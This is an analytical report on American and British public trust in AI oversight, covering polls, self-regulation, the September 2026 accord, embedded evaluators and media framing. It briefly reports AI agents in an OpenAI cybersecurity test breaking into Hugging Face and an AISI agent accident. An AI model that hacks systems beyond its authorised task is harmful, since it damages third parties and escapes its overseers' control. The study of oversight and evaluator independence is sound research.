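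The researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict whether people thought AI was good or bad from their answers to 287 other items, and tested it on people whose answers it had not seen. Given one person who thought AI was good and one who thought it was bad, the model could tell them apart 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most useful item by far was whether people believed that science and technology make the world better. Confidence in government was not a consistent predictor. In some cases, having more confidence in government than one's compatriots shifted the prediction towards an unfavourable view of AI.

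Flanders and Nungsari also sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values and social position, leaving out their opinions of AI. The group most favourable to AI, at 62%, were secular individualists with relatively weak confidence in institutions. A group they call "institution-trusting civic joiners" was at 56%, slightly below average. But within several groups, people with more confidence in institutions thought better of AI. Differences between the groups explained less than 1% of the variation in opinion, and the results for institutional confidence changed when the researchers grouped respondents differently.

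Trust in institutions carries over to AI in some settings but not in others, which is a reason to doubt that opinion of a company always carries over to its regulator. The comparison is indirect, because the survey covered attitudes to AI as a whole, not to the bodies that oversee it, and a regulator's relationship with a company differs from a government's relationship with a technology.

### Experiments from other fields

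No published experiment seems to have tested how learning about an AI developer's conduct, or about its support for a rule, affects people's trust in the regulator. Research on other subjects gives partial evidence.

*Political Scandals and Vertical contagion* concludes that a scandal can affect how people judge politicians at another level of government who had no part in it. Those politicians share a profession with the people involved in the scandal, whereas a regulator and a company have opposing roles. Distrust should therefore spread less between a regulator and a company, unless people see them as partners.

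*Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* describes an experiment with a representative sample of 2,112 Swiss voters. Some of them read accusations that companies had exaggerated their environmental achievements. The accusations lowered people's belief that self-regulation works, but this change in attitude had only a limited effect on demand for government regulation. This is a reason for caution about the rival argument, because people can lose faith in companies without turning to the state to the same degree.

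*Varieties of regulatory regimes and their effect on citizens' trust in firms* (2023) reports two survey experiments on financial technology with 1,195 people in total. Respondents trusted a firm less when the regulator used an alternative to traditional state regulation. If they had high trust in the regulator, however, their trust in the firm rose even when the regulator relied on the firm's pledges. In these experiments, trust in the regulator affected trust in the firm, which could also explain the correlations in the two surveys. Voluntary testing agreements resemble pledges, so a respected institute might improve the reputations of the developers that sign them. Its own reputation would then be at greater risk if one of them misbehaved.

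A poll on campaign money bears more directly on the claim that links with AI companies do damage. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports a survey of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio before the November midterms. The polling group Data for Progress and Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI rules, sponsored it. About three-quarters of voters, and about three in five Republicans, said they would be less likely to support a candidate who received money from political committees backed by AI companies or their executives.

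This is weak evidence about regulators. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and there was no comparison group that read about a candidate without AI money. Many people also dislike any outside money in politics. About 85% were concerned about spending by AI companies and executives, but roughly 72% were also concerned about spending by the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobby group. Taking a company's money is also a closer tie than cooperating with it, and neither CAISSI nor Britain's AISI depends on developers for its budget.

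Boeing's conduct was part of the reason the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lost credibility with foreign regulators over the 737 MAX. After the aircraft's second crash, in March 2019, China and the European Union grounded it before the FAA did. European officials had long relied heavily on American certification, but this time they carried out their own review and flight tests. They cleared the plane in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

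But the case is not pure spillover, because people who thought less of the American regulator were also judging its own decision to leave much of the certification work to Boeing. An AI institute would be in the same position if it had declared a model safe shortly before the model caused serious harm, but not if it had never tested the model.

A proper experiment on AI would need four groups. Half of the respondents would read about a developer's misconduct and half would read something neutral. Within each half, one group would read that the regulator depends on voluntary agreements with the developer, and the other that it can compel the developer to cooperate. Everyone would then rate the regulator and say whether a company should have to obey it. If the spillover argument is right, misconduct should do more damage to the dependent regulator. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point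 difference in that damage, researchers would need about 3,100 people in each group, or 12,500 in total. Most surveys on AI are far too small for this.

### Wanting control from people one doubts

Even if some distrust spreads, it may not stop people from wanting regulation. In the co/efficient survey, 58% of registered voters favoured more federal regulation of AI, and 83% distrusted Congress to regulate it responsibly. At least 41% must therefore have held both opinions, which is about seven in ten of those who wanted more regulation. Among Demand Progress's respondents, 86% wanted developers to meet minimum national safety standards before releasing new models, while 7% wanted developers to decide for themselves. In the same survey, 78% thought that technology companies had too much influence over AI policy, so at least 64% must have thought this and still wanted the standards.

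Republicans are a harder test because many of them are wary of regulation in general. In the Demand Progress survey, 61% of Republicans worried more that the government would regulate business too much than too little. On AI, 62% worried that the government would not regulate enough. At least 23% of Republicans therefore worried about too much regulation of business in general but too little regulation of AI.

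AI may not be unusual in this respect. Public Affairs Council's *Lack of Trust Translates Into Perceived Need for Regulation* (2013) found that Americans were more likely to call an industry under-regulated if they thought it less trustworthy. Health insurers, drug companies and banks were among the least trusted industries and were the three most often called under-regulated. People who found an industry more trustworthy tended to say it had the right amount of regulation rather than too much.

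This evidence shows whether people want rules, but according to the spillover argument, people will also refuse to accept a regulator's decisions. The best evidence on acceptance is Verasight's June 2026 survey, in which more Americans wanted the government to have the final say on safety than trusted its judgement over Anthropic's. But few adults used the models that the government had withdrawn, so most respondents had lost nothing. Opinion might differ if a regulator withdrew ChatGPT, which far more people use.

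Developers have to follow a regulator's orders whether or not the public approves. Citizens who distrust the regulator can still resist, for example by ignoring a warning or switching to a foreign model. They can also complain to legislators, who may then cut the regulator's powers or budget. Distrust would therefore do most of its harm through politics, and that harm could take years to show up.

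### The break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In November, California sued OpenAI. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

The spillover argument predicts that such an event would lower confidence in the government as an overseer, while the rival argument predicts that it would raise demand for government action. Spillover should be weaker than in Boeing's case, because the harm came from a company's test rather than from a product a regulator had approved. The lawsuit should weaken it further, at least for California's authorities, since a state that sues a company does not look like its partner.

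The available polls show no large fall in confidence. About two-thirds of Americans doubted the government on AI in both Pew's February survey and the CBS News poll in September. The questions were worded differently, so comparing the polls could miss a fall of several points, though not a collapse.

Quinnipiac's March poll showed that demand for government action was already high before July. In May, Balara reported that 51% of registered voters wanted the federal government to have a great deal of responsibility for AI, while 54% said the same of the technology industry. Respondents could choose both.

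The clearest later evidence comes from a University of Georgia telephone poll of 1,000 likely voters in the state, conducted for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution between 7 and 15 October. Nearly seven in ten said that the government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves, including 82% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. The overall share is somewhat higher than the 62% of likely voters nationally who preferred government-led standards in the AI Policy Institute's June poll, but the two polls covered different populations and asked different questions.

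Other events could also explain a rise. AISI disclosed its own accident with AI agents in August. In late September, leading developers signed voluntary commitments at the White House, and Trump described them to reporters as a way for the companies to "self-police". The Georgia poll took place soon afterwards, so some respondents may have been reacting to the commitments rather than the break-in.

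The Annenberg Public Policy Center's surveys could allow a cleaner comparison. The centre repeated the core questions of its February and March survey with 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, and both rounds used a probability-based panel. A third round with the same questions could detect changes of about 4 points since the summer. It could not attribute them to OpenAI alone, and it would not measure opinion of CAISSI unless the centre added a question that names CAISSI.

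The lawsuit offers a better test because it involves one state. As the case proceeds, pollsters could repeatedly ask people in California and in similar states without a lawsuit how much they trust their state government to oversee AI companies. If trust rose only in California, the most likely reason would be that people had seen a public authority act against a developer. Nobody seems to have published such a poll, and without one from before November, researchers would have to start from opinions the lawsuit may already have changed.

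## Company self-governance and public consent

California sued OpenAI only after the company's agents had broken into another firm's systems. In the United States, developers have designed, agreed to or invited most of the checks that apply before a model causes harm. A company that breaks its word may face a court case under one of these arrangements and only embarrassment under another, though people often call them all "self-regulation".

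### Who can punish a breach

| Form | Example | Who can punish a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own safety framework | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Nobody under AI law |
| A joint industry pledge | The White House accord of September 2026 | Nobody by law, though officials and other signatories can complain |
| Outside evaluation by invitation | METR's work inside Anthropic | Nobody by law, though the evaluator can publish criticism or leave |
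| A law that makes companies publish and follow a framework | California's SB 53 | The state, in court |

A developer that breaks its own framework may still face a deception claim if customers or investors relied on it, but companies can avoid this by changing the framework. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026, according to TIME, Anthropic dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless its safety measures were adequate. Both companies pointed to competition, since a careful developer that stops may fall behind careless ones. A joint pledge is meant to solve this problem by having rivals make the same promise.

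California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and justify any significant change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Its fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 also requires annual independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes as a first among the states.

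In California, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it, while the European Union can fine developers 3% of turnover. The state laws also leave most of a framework's content to the company, so a developer that can be fined for breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. Publishing the frameworks works against this incentive, but only if critics compare them across companies.

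### The case for self-governance and the case against

The case for self-governance is that developers know their models best, have complete access to them and can act faster than a legislature. *Trump’s AI Accord*, a National Law Review commentary on the September accord, adds that detailed technical rules could quickly become outdated, while a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may last longer.

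This is a good argument for letting developers choose their own controls, but a weaker one for letting them decide whether the controls work, because an outsider with enough access can judge that too. The state laws already separate these two decisions to some extent. Speed also has a drawback, since a company can drop a promise as quickly as it made one.

The case against self-governance is that developers would judge their own conduct while under pressure to release products. Defenders reply that an accident at one company would hurt all of them, so they have a reason to watch each other. Trump made this argument about the September accord, saying, "They're really going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

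Self-regulation has had mixed results in other industries. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees credited it with improving safety. Every utility feared that another accident anywhere could destroy the industry, and the institute was backed by a federal regulator that could close plants. The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no such backing. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

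AI developers' own record is also mixed. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and others joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The average was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights without saying so would also have scored zero, so the study measures openness better than conduct, though the public can only go by what companies disclose.

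### The White House accord

Six technology executives signed the 2026 accord alongside Trump, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. They came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Nearly two dozen attended the White House lunch on 29 September that produced the accord, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, and the accord is sometimes described as an agreement with about twenty executives.

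Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta came up with the idea for the accord and circulated a draft before the lunch. The heads of several other companies came but didn't sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos. Both companies had joined the 2023 commitments.

On a single page, the signatories commit to four things:

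- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and the possibility that a model hacks into systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both

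The accord's commitments are not legally binding, though Trump called the accord "morally binding". The National Law Review commentary points out that the document contains no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance, and sets no standard for who counts as independent or what an auditor must test. Companies don't have to publish the audits, so the public may have only a company's own claim that it passed. The text leaves room for binding rules later, in a sentence quoted by CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

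The accord originally had no timetable, but on 3 December the six companies and the government's task force agreed on one (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The White House statement says only that companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date (quoted in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

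The accord is not entirely voluntary. The administration used export controls against Anthropic in June and may use them again, so a signatory that ignored the accord might be penalized. Officials would decide on any penalty at their own discretion, without a public rule.

### What the critics said

Several experts quoted in AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* criticized the reliance on companies' good intentions. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC), questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the year's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. But Shri Narayanan, an engineer at USC, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom needed for innovation,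 including in safety.

Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells audits of this kind. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. An auditor might help design the controls it later approves, or accept a scope so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai would gain from the stricter standards she proposes, such as minimum qualifications and disclosure of conflicts of interest, but the gap she describes is plain from the text.

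The AP also noted that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what the accord describes. The accord's main novelty may be political. Eastland recalls that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", and that administration officials had been suspicious of the evaluators' ideological leanings. Trump's signature makes it harder for Republicans to treat outside evaluation as the other side's cause.

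In Scharpf's terms, the accord has little input legitimacy. An elected president signed it, but one of the companies it covers apparently wrote the draft, Congress did not vote on it, and citizens have no formal means of changing it. Public acceptance will have to depend on its results, which the public may never see.

### Whether promises reduce demand for law

The pre-emption hypothesis is that voluntary action by companies reduces public support for binding rules. (It is separate from federal preemption of state laws.) This could happen even if people reason sensibly. Suppose a voter supports a law because she thinks it would prevent harm worth 10 and impose costs of 6. She then hears that companies have adopted a programme, which she believes prevents half the harm. By her estimate, the law would now add a benefit of only 5, less than its cost, so she stops supporting it. If the programme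 prevents only a tenth of the harm, the law would still add a benefit of 9, and she has been misled into opposing it.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2019) used experiments on environmental policy to study how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary programmes by companies. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

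Self-regulation that heads off a law can still benefit the public. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model in which companies restrain themselves just enough to keep consumers from organising to demand a law. Under some conditions everyone gains, because consumers get part of the benefit without the cost of a political fight. But companies in the model act because they fear a law, so they lose their reason for restraint if the government rules one out. On the day of the accord, Trump promised to "never stifle the growth" of AI.

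No published experiment seems to have tested pre-emption with AI developers, but there are reasons to expect a weaker effect than in the environmental studies. The voter in the example changed her mind because she believed the programme worked, and *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll in which 74% of Americans did not trust the leaders of AI companies. The accord also lacks the full participation that had the strongest effect in 2019. However, few people know what outside evaluators do, and a headline about "independent auditors" might sound like a solution. A president's signature might especially reassure his supporters.

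The 2023 commitments provide a rough test. Fortune (2023) described them as an immediate measure while the White House pressed Congress for legislation. It also quoted James Steyer of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, who doubted that technology companies would "walk the walk". A YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute finished on 21 July 2023, the day of the announcement. According to Axios' *Exclusive poll*, 82% of the 1,001 voters surveyed did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, while 56% supported a federal agency for it and 14% opposed one.

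The companies' 2023 commitments don't appear to have satisfied the public, since large majorities still wanted more regulation in 2025 and 2026. The survey questions were worded too differently to support a more precise conclusion. Federal testing of advanced models is still voluntary more than three years after the commitments. If the commitments pre-empted anything, it may have been legislation, though many other things could explain why Congress did not act.

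### Polls taken around the accord

No major poll seems to have described the accord to people and asked what they thought of it. The polling figures reported alongside news of the accord mostly come from surveys that began before it or asked about something else.

The Quinnipiac poll was finished before the lunch, so it can only show the public opinion that the signatories were responding to. Eastland reports that more than seven in ten voters in the poll preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails. On 2 October, MediaPost (2026) reported a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Three days is too short for the news to have changed many of those answers.

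The Los Angeles Times reported that about eight in ten adults in an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But respondents could have given that answer without having heard of the accord.

The University of Georgia poll from mid-October is more useful because it was later and gave respondents a choice between government action and company self-regulation. A large majority favored government action, which is evidence against a collapse in demand for it. A smaller fall can't be ruled out, because no earlier Georgia poll included the same question.

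Quinnipiac could test whether the accord changed public opinion on independent safety standards by repeating its September question. Comparing two polls of its usual size could detect a drop of about 4 points. If Quinnipiac also described the accord to a random half of the new sample, it could separate the accord's effect from other causes of a drop.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October, two weeks after the accord, Anthropic gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to its internal systems, roughly as if they worked there. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. The company says evaluators need expertise and independence, and that independence rules out holding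 shares in the company they evaluate.

Researchers had previously worried that developers could influence reviews by restricting publication and controlling access, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's arrangements now have three levels with different rules on publication, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI followed in November with its own scheme, described in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

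| Evaluator | The company's power over what it publishes |
|---|---|
| METR's six staff inside Anthropic | Can remove narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design |
| Anthropic's middle level | Cannot block publication |
| Anthropic's lowest level, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio | Can refuse permission to publish |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | Can remove confidential information and ask for a delay |

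A company's power to refuse permission to publish matters even if the company seldom uses it. In a hypothetical example, outside reviewers finish ten reports on a developer, three of them critical, and the company approves the seven favourable reports and one critical one. Even if all eight published reports are accurate, they give readers the wrong overall impression, because only one in eight is critical when the true share is three in ten.

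Redaction is less harmful if readers know about it. METR can describe what Anthropic removed from the embedded reports without revealing the redacted content, and can say whether it thinks the redactions were justified. But an evaluator that needs permission to publish may be unable to tell anyone that a report exists.

### What the November report showed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of redaction in practice. METR wrote it under a separate, older agreement that let Anthropic remove any information that was not already public. METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier.

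METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR disclosed this at the top of the report and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster".

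Both parts of that defence are plausible, and an outsider can't tell how much of the missing material each one covers. Most readers therefore have to trust METR where they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic. That is an improvement if METR has less to gain from a flattering answer, which seems to be the case. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. However, the companies it evaluates give it free access to their models, which it also uses for its own research.

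The report also disclosed an estimate that Anthropic had not made public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it was more reassuring than the private one. An evaluator who had seen only public documents could not have pointed this out.

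### Could the public tell the difference?

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators place permanently inside large banks. The comparison is fair for daily access, but bank examiners work for a public authority, and a bank can't ask them to leave. METR is there by Anthropic's choice, and no law obliges the company to renew the arrangement or act on what METR finds.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs also thinks the comparison is too favorable to Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people can't audit a leading developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week". Neither man has any special knowledge of METR's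 agreement, but Krell's point about numbers is easy to check by watching whether the team grows.

Newspapers will probably describe all of these arrangements as "independent". Reports on METR's November findings called it an independent monitoring group, which is accurate about its ownership and funding. The important differences are in the terms of access, and most of them concern who can stop a report from being published, what the company can remove, whether the evaluator can disclose those removals, and who can end the evaluator's access. METR's November report covers removals in its opening lines. If every evaluator did this, journalists could summarize the answer in a sentence, and citizens would have a usable sign of independence without having to understand the tests.

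### What people say they want

In June 2026, Verasight also asked American adults about the two things that most clearly separate these schemes. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 89% supported requiring independent, third-party review of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them, and 89% supported requiring companies to publish their safety test results. At least 78% must therefore have supported both. Democrats and Republicans hardly differed, with 91% and 87% supporting review and 90% and 88% supporting disclosure.

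The two figures are probably somewhat inflated. Support and opposition add up to 100%, so these questions apparently had no "not sure" option. On questions that did offer one, a third of people said they didn't have enough information to judge the motives behind the companies' own proposals for regulation, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the dispute between Anthropic and the government to say whom they trusted more. Some of the 89% must have had no settled opinion but found the idea agreeable. The share who strongly supported each requirement, 53% for review and 55% for disclosure, is a safer estimate of firm support. Strong support for disclosure was 63% among people aged 65 and over and 47% among those under 30.

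Neither question mentioned costs, prices or Anthropic's reason for its redactions, which is that disclosure might help a rival. People might accept some redaction if they heard that argument, and a survey could test this by giving half the sample McCandlish's explanation.

The September accord meets these wishes only in part. It only promises outside review, and it leaves publication to the companies. California's law requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and Illinois will require audits from 2028, so the two states' laws together come closer to meeting these wishes than either does alone. American voters' preference for required over voluntary review suggests that a pledge will not satisfy most of them even if the companies keep it. Public consent to self-governance may be easier to win elsewhere or for other uses of AI, since Lundgren and Tallberg found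 more openness to company rules in Brazil and for AI at work.

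## The effect of media coverage

Few citizens will read a METR report or a developer's safety framework. Those who hear of either will usually do so through the news, so journalists affect both how often people think about the institutions that oversee AI and what opinion they form of them.

### Attention and interpretation

Agenda-setting is the effect of news on what people think about. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the term in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), after asking 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the main issues in the 1968 presidential election. The voters' ranking of the issues almost exactly matched the amount of coverage each received (a correlation of 0.97). But journalists may have been covering what voters already cared about. King, Schneer and White avoided this problem in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression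 and Influence National Agendas* (2017) by persuading 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on a chosen subject in randomly selected weeks. Over the following week, the extra social media posts on the subject came to about 63% of a normal day's volume.

AI gets plenty of coverage but still ranks low on the public agenda. In late August, a month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Ipsos (2026) asked 1,215 American adults to name the country's most important problem. The economy and jobs were named by 22%. AI was not among the 14 problems listed, and only 7% gave some other answer. However, someone who feared losing a job to AI would have counted under the economy.

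Framing is the effect that a news story's emphasis has on how people think about an issue. In a 1997 American experiment, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley found that viewers were more tolerant of a Ku Klux Klan rally when television news treated it as a matter of free speech than when it treated it as a threat to public order. Coverage of AISI's accident in July also differed in emphasis, with some reporters writing about a model that had gone rogue and some commentators about an institute that had attacked strangers by mistake.

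### Is trust easier to lose than to win?

The American psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993) that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students how 45 invented news items about a nuclear power plant would change their trust in its managers, and the bad news had far more effect than the good. Slovic offered several reasons. An accident is a definite event, whereas safe operation is the absence of accidents and makes no headlines. People also give bad news more weight and find its sources more believable. And people who distrust an organisation avoid the contact with it that might change their minds.

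The only good news that had a large effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would monitor the plant and have legal authority to close it. If the same is true of AI, news of a clean test would do little to raise trust in AISI, but the power to stop a release might raise it a good deal.

Some of this asymmetry is reasonable. In the earlier example of a possibly careless overseer, one reported incident raised a citizen's suspicion by 26 percentage points, while a year without one lowered it by 4.

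Slovic's students may also have already disliked nuclear power, which would have made them readier to believe bad news about it. Poortinga and Pidgeon examined this in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), using news about genetically modified food in Britain. People with firm opinions interpreted each event to fit them. The asymmetry was clearest among people with no firm opinion either way, who gave more weight to bad news than to good. If that holds for AI, the asymmetry should be strongest for bodies like AISI and CAISI, because few people have firm opinions about them.

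Polls show that opinion of AI can recover as well as fall. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Nearly all of the two-year improvement was lost in one year, as Slovic would have expected. The share who trust businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but was still above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

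### What an article does to its readers

In May 2024, researchers at Georgia State University tested how news about AI changes American opinion, and published their results in Science Communication in 2025. One group read an invented article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Another read an article of similar length on the harm AI could do in the same areas, and a control group read neither. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The table shows how far each article moved the average answer from the control group's.

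| Outcome | Positive article | Negative article |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have good effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| The benefits of AI outweigh the risks | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| Federal regulation of AI is important | no clear effect | +0.21 |
| Science solves problems more than it creates them | no clear effect | −0.22 |
| Scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI | no clear effect | +0.31 |

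The negative article had two to three times as much effect as the positive one on the first two outcomes. This fits Slovic's claim, but the negative article may simply have been more persuasive.

The effect on support for regulation was small. The published significance level implies that answers had a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the negative article raised support by a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. That would move a person from the middle of the control group to about its 55th percentile. Most Americans already want more regulation, which leaves less room for an article to persuade them.

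The comparison with the control group is also flawed, because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, and the control group had no article to read. The final sample had 1,330 people in the control group and 829 and 877 in the groups that read an article. If the groups started out equal, the researchers lost more than a third of the readers, and those who remained were probably more interested in AI. The comparison between the two articles is more reliable, because both groups lost similar shares.

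Shorter messages have less effect. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) showed Americans one sentence about either the promise or the dangers of AI. Support for developing AI was 59% after the positive sentence, 55% after the negative one and 58% among people shown neither. Scrolling past a headline is probably more like reading one of these sentences than like reading 400 words for a survey.

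Good news can reduce demand for regulation on some subjects. In an experiment on AI's environmental effects, positive messages lowered support for regulation and negative ones raised it. The Georgia State article covered several benefits at once, so it is unclear whether any one of them alone would have had the same effect.

### Extinction and present harms

Some critics say that stories about AI wiping out humanity distract people from the harm it already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. All three included Americans, and the second also included Britons. Each group saw five headlines with opening lines about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits, except a control group, which saw none.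 ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines and opening lines from real ones in the style of the New York Times.

Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the increase in the third could be chance. In the third experiment, people in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

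In the second experiment, however, the existential headlines lowered people's ratings of how serious the impact of immediate harms would be, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if all were false. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed significance. In the third experiment, the ratings rose by 0.11, with a margin of error that rules out a fall of more than about 0.2. The difference between the two experiments is rather large for chance alone and may come from their designs, since half of the participants in the second were British and each participant rated only one statement about each kind of risk.

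The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people dismiss present harms. They are weaker evidence about whether the headlines distract people from those harms, because the questions reminded everybody of them. To test for distraction, researchers could ask people to list the problems with AI in their own words. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the result leaves open whether talk of extinction changes what institutions fund and what regulators attend to.

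Campaigners have reached similar conclusions about what worries people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raised concern more than messages about extinction did. They work for organisations that want the public more involved in AI governance, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. In October 2026, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73% of Americans saw a high risk of hacking, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. The summer's news of AI agents breaking into computer systems may explain why hacking ranked above the other two, but there is no earlier figure with the same wording to compare.

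### Whom the stories quote

Sources influence how journalists frame a story. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen studied 760 articles from six British news outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). About a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements or research.

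Officials are probably quoted more often now than in 2018, four years before ChatGPT and five before Britain set up its AI Safety Institute (AISI). If the media still quote companies far more often than officials, people hear about AI mostly from the companies that AISI tests and seldom from AISI.

Later studies counted themes instead of sources. Nguyen and Hekman (2024) found that four outlets, including the New York Times and the Guardian, wrote more and more about AI's risks between 2010 and 2021. *Exploring AI identity* (2025) reports that news sites in Singapore wrote more about risk, regulation, responsibility and conflict after ChatGPT's launch.

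### A rise of three points

Reuters and the polling company Ipsos have asked Americans since March 2026 whether AI is having a positive or negative effect on society. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39% said negative in a poll that ended on 20 September, up from 36% in August and the highest so far. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. These figures do not show whether the news made people more negative.

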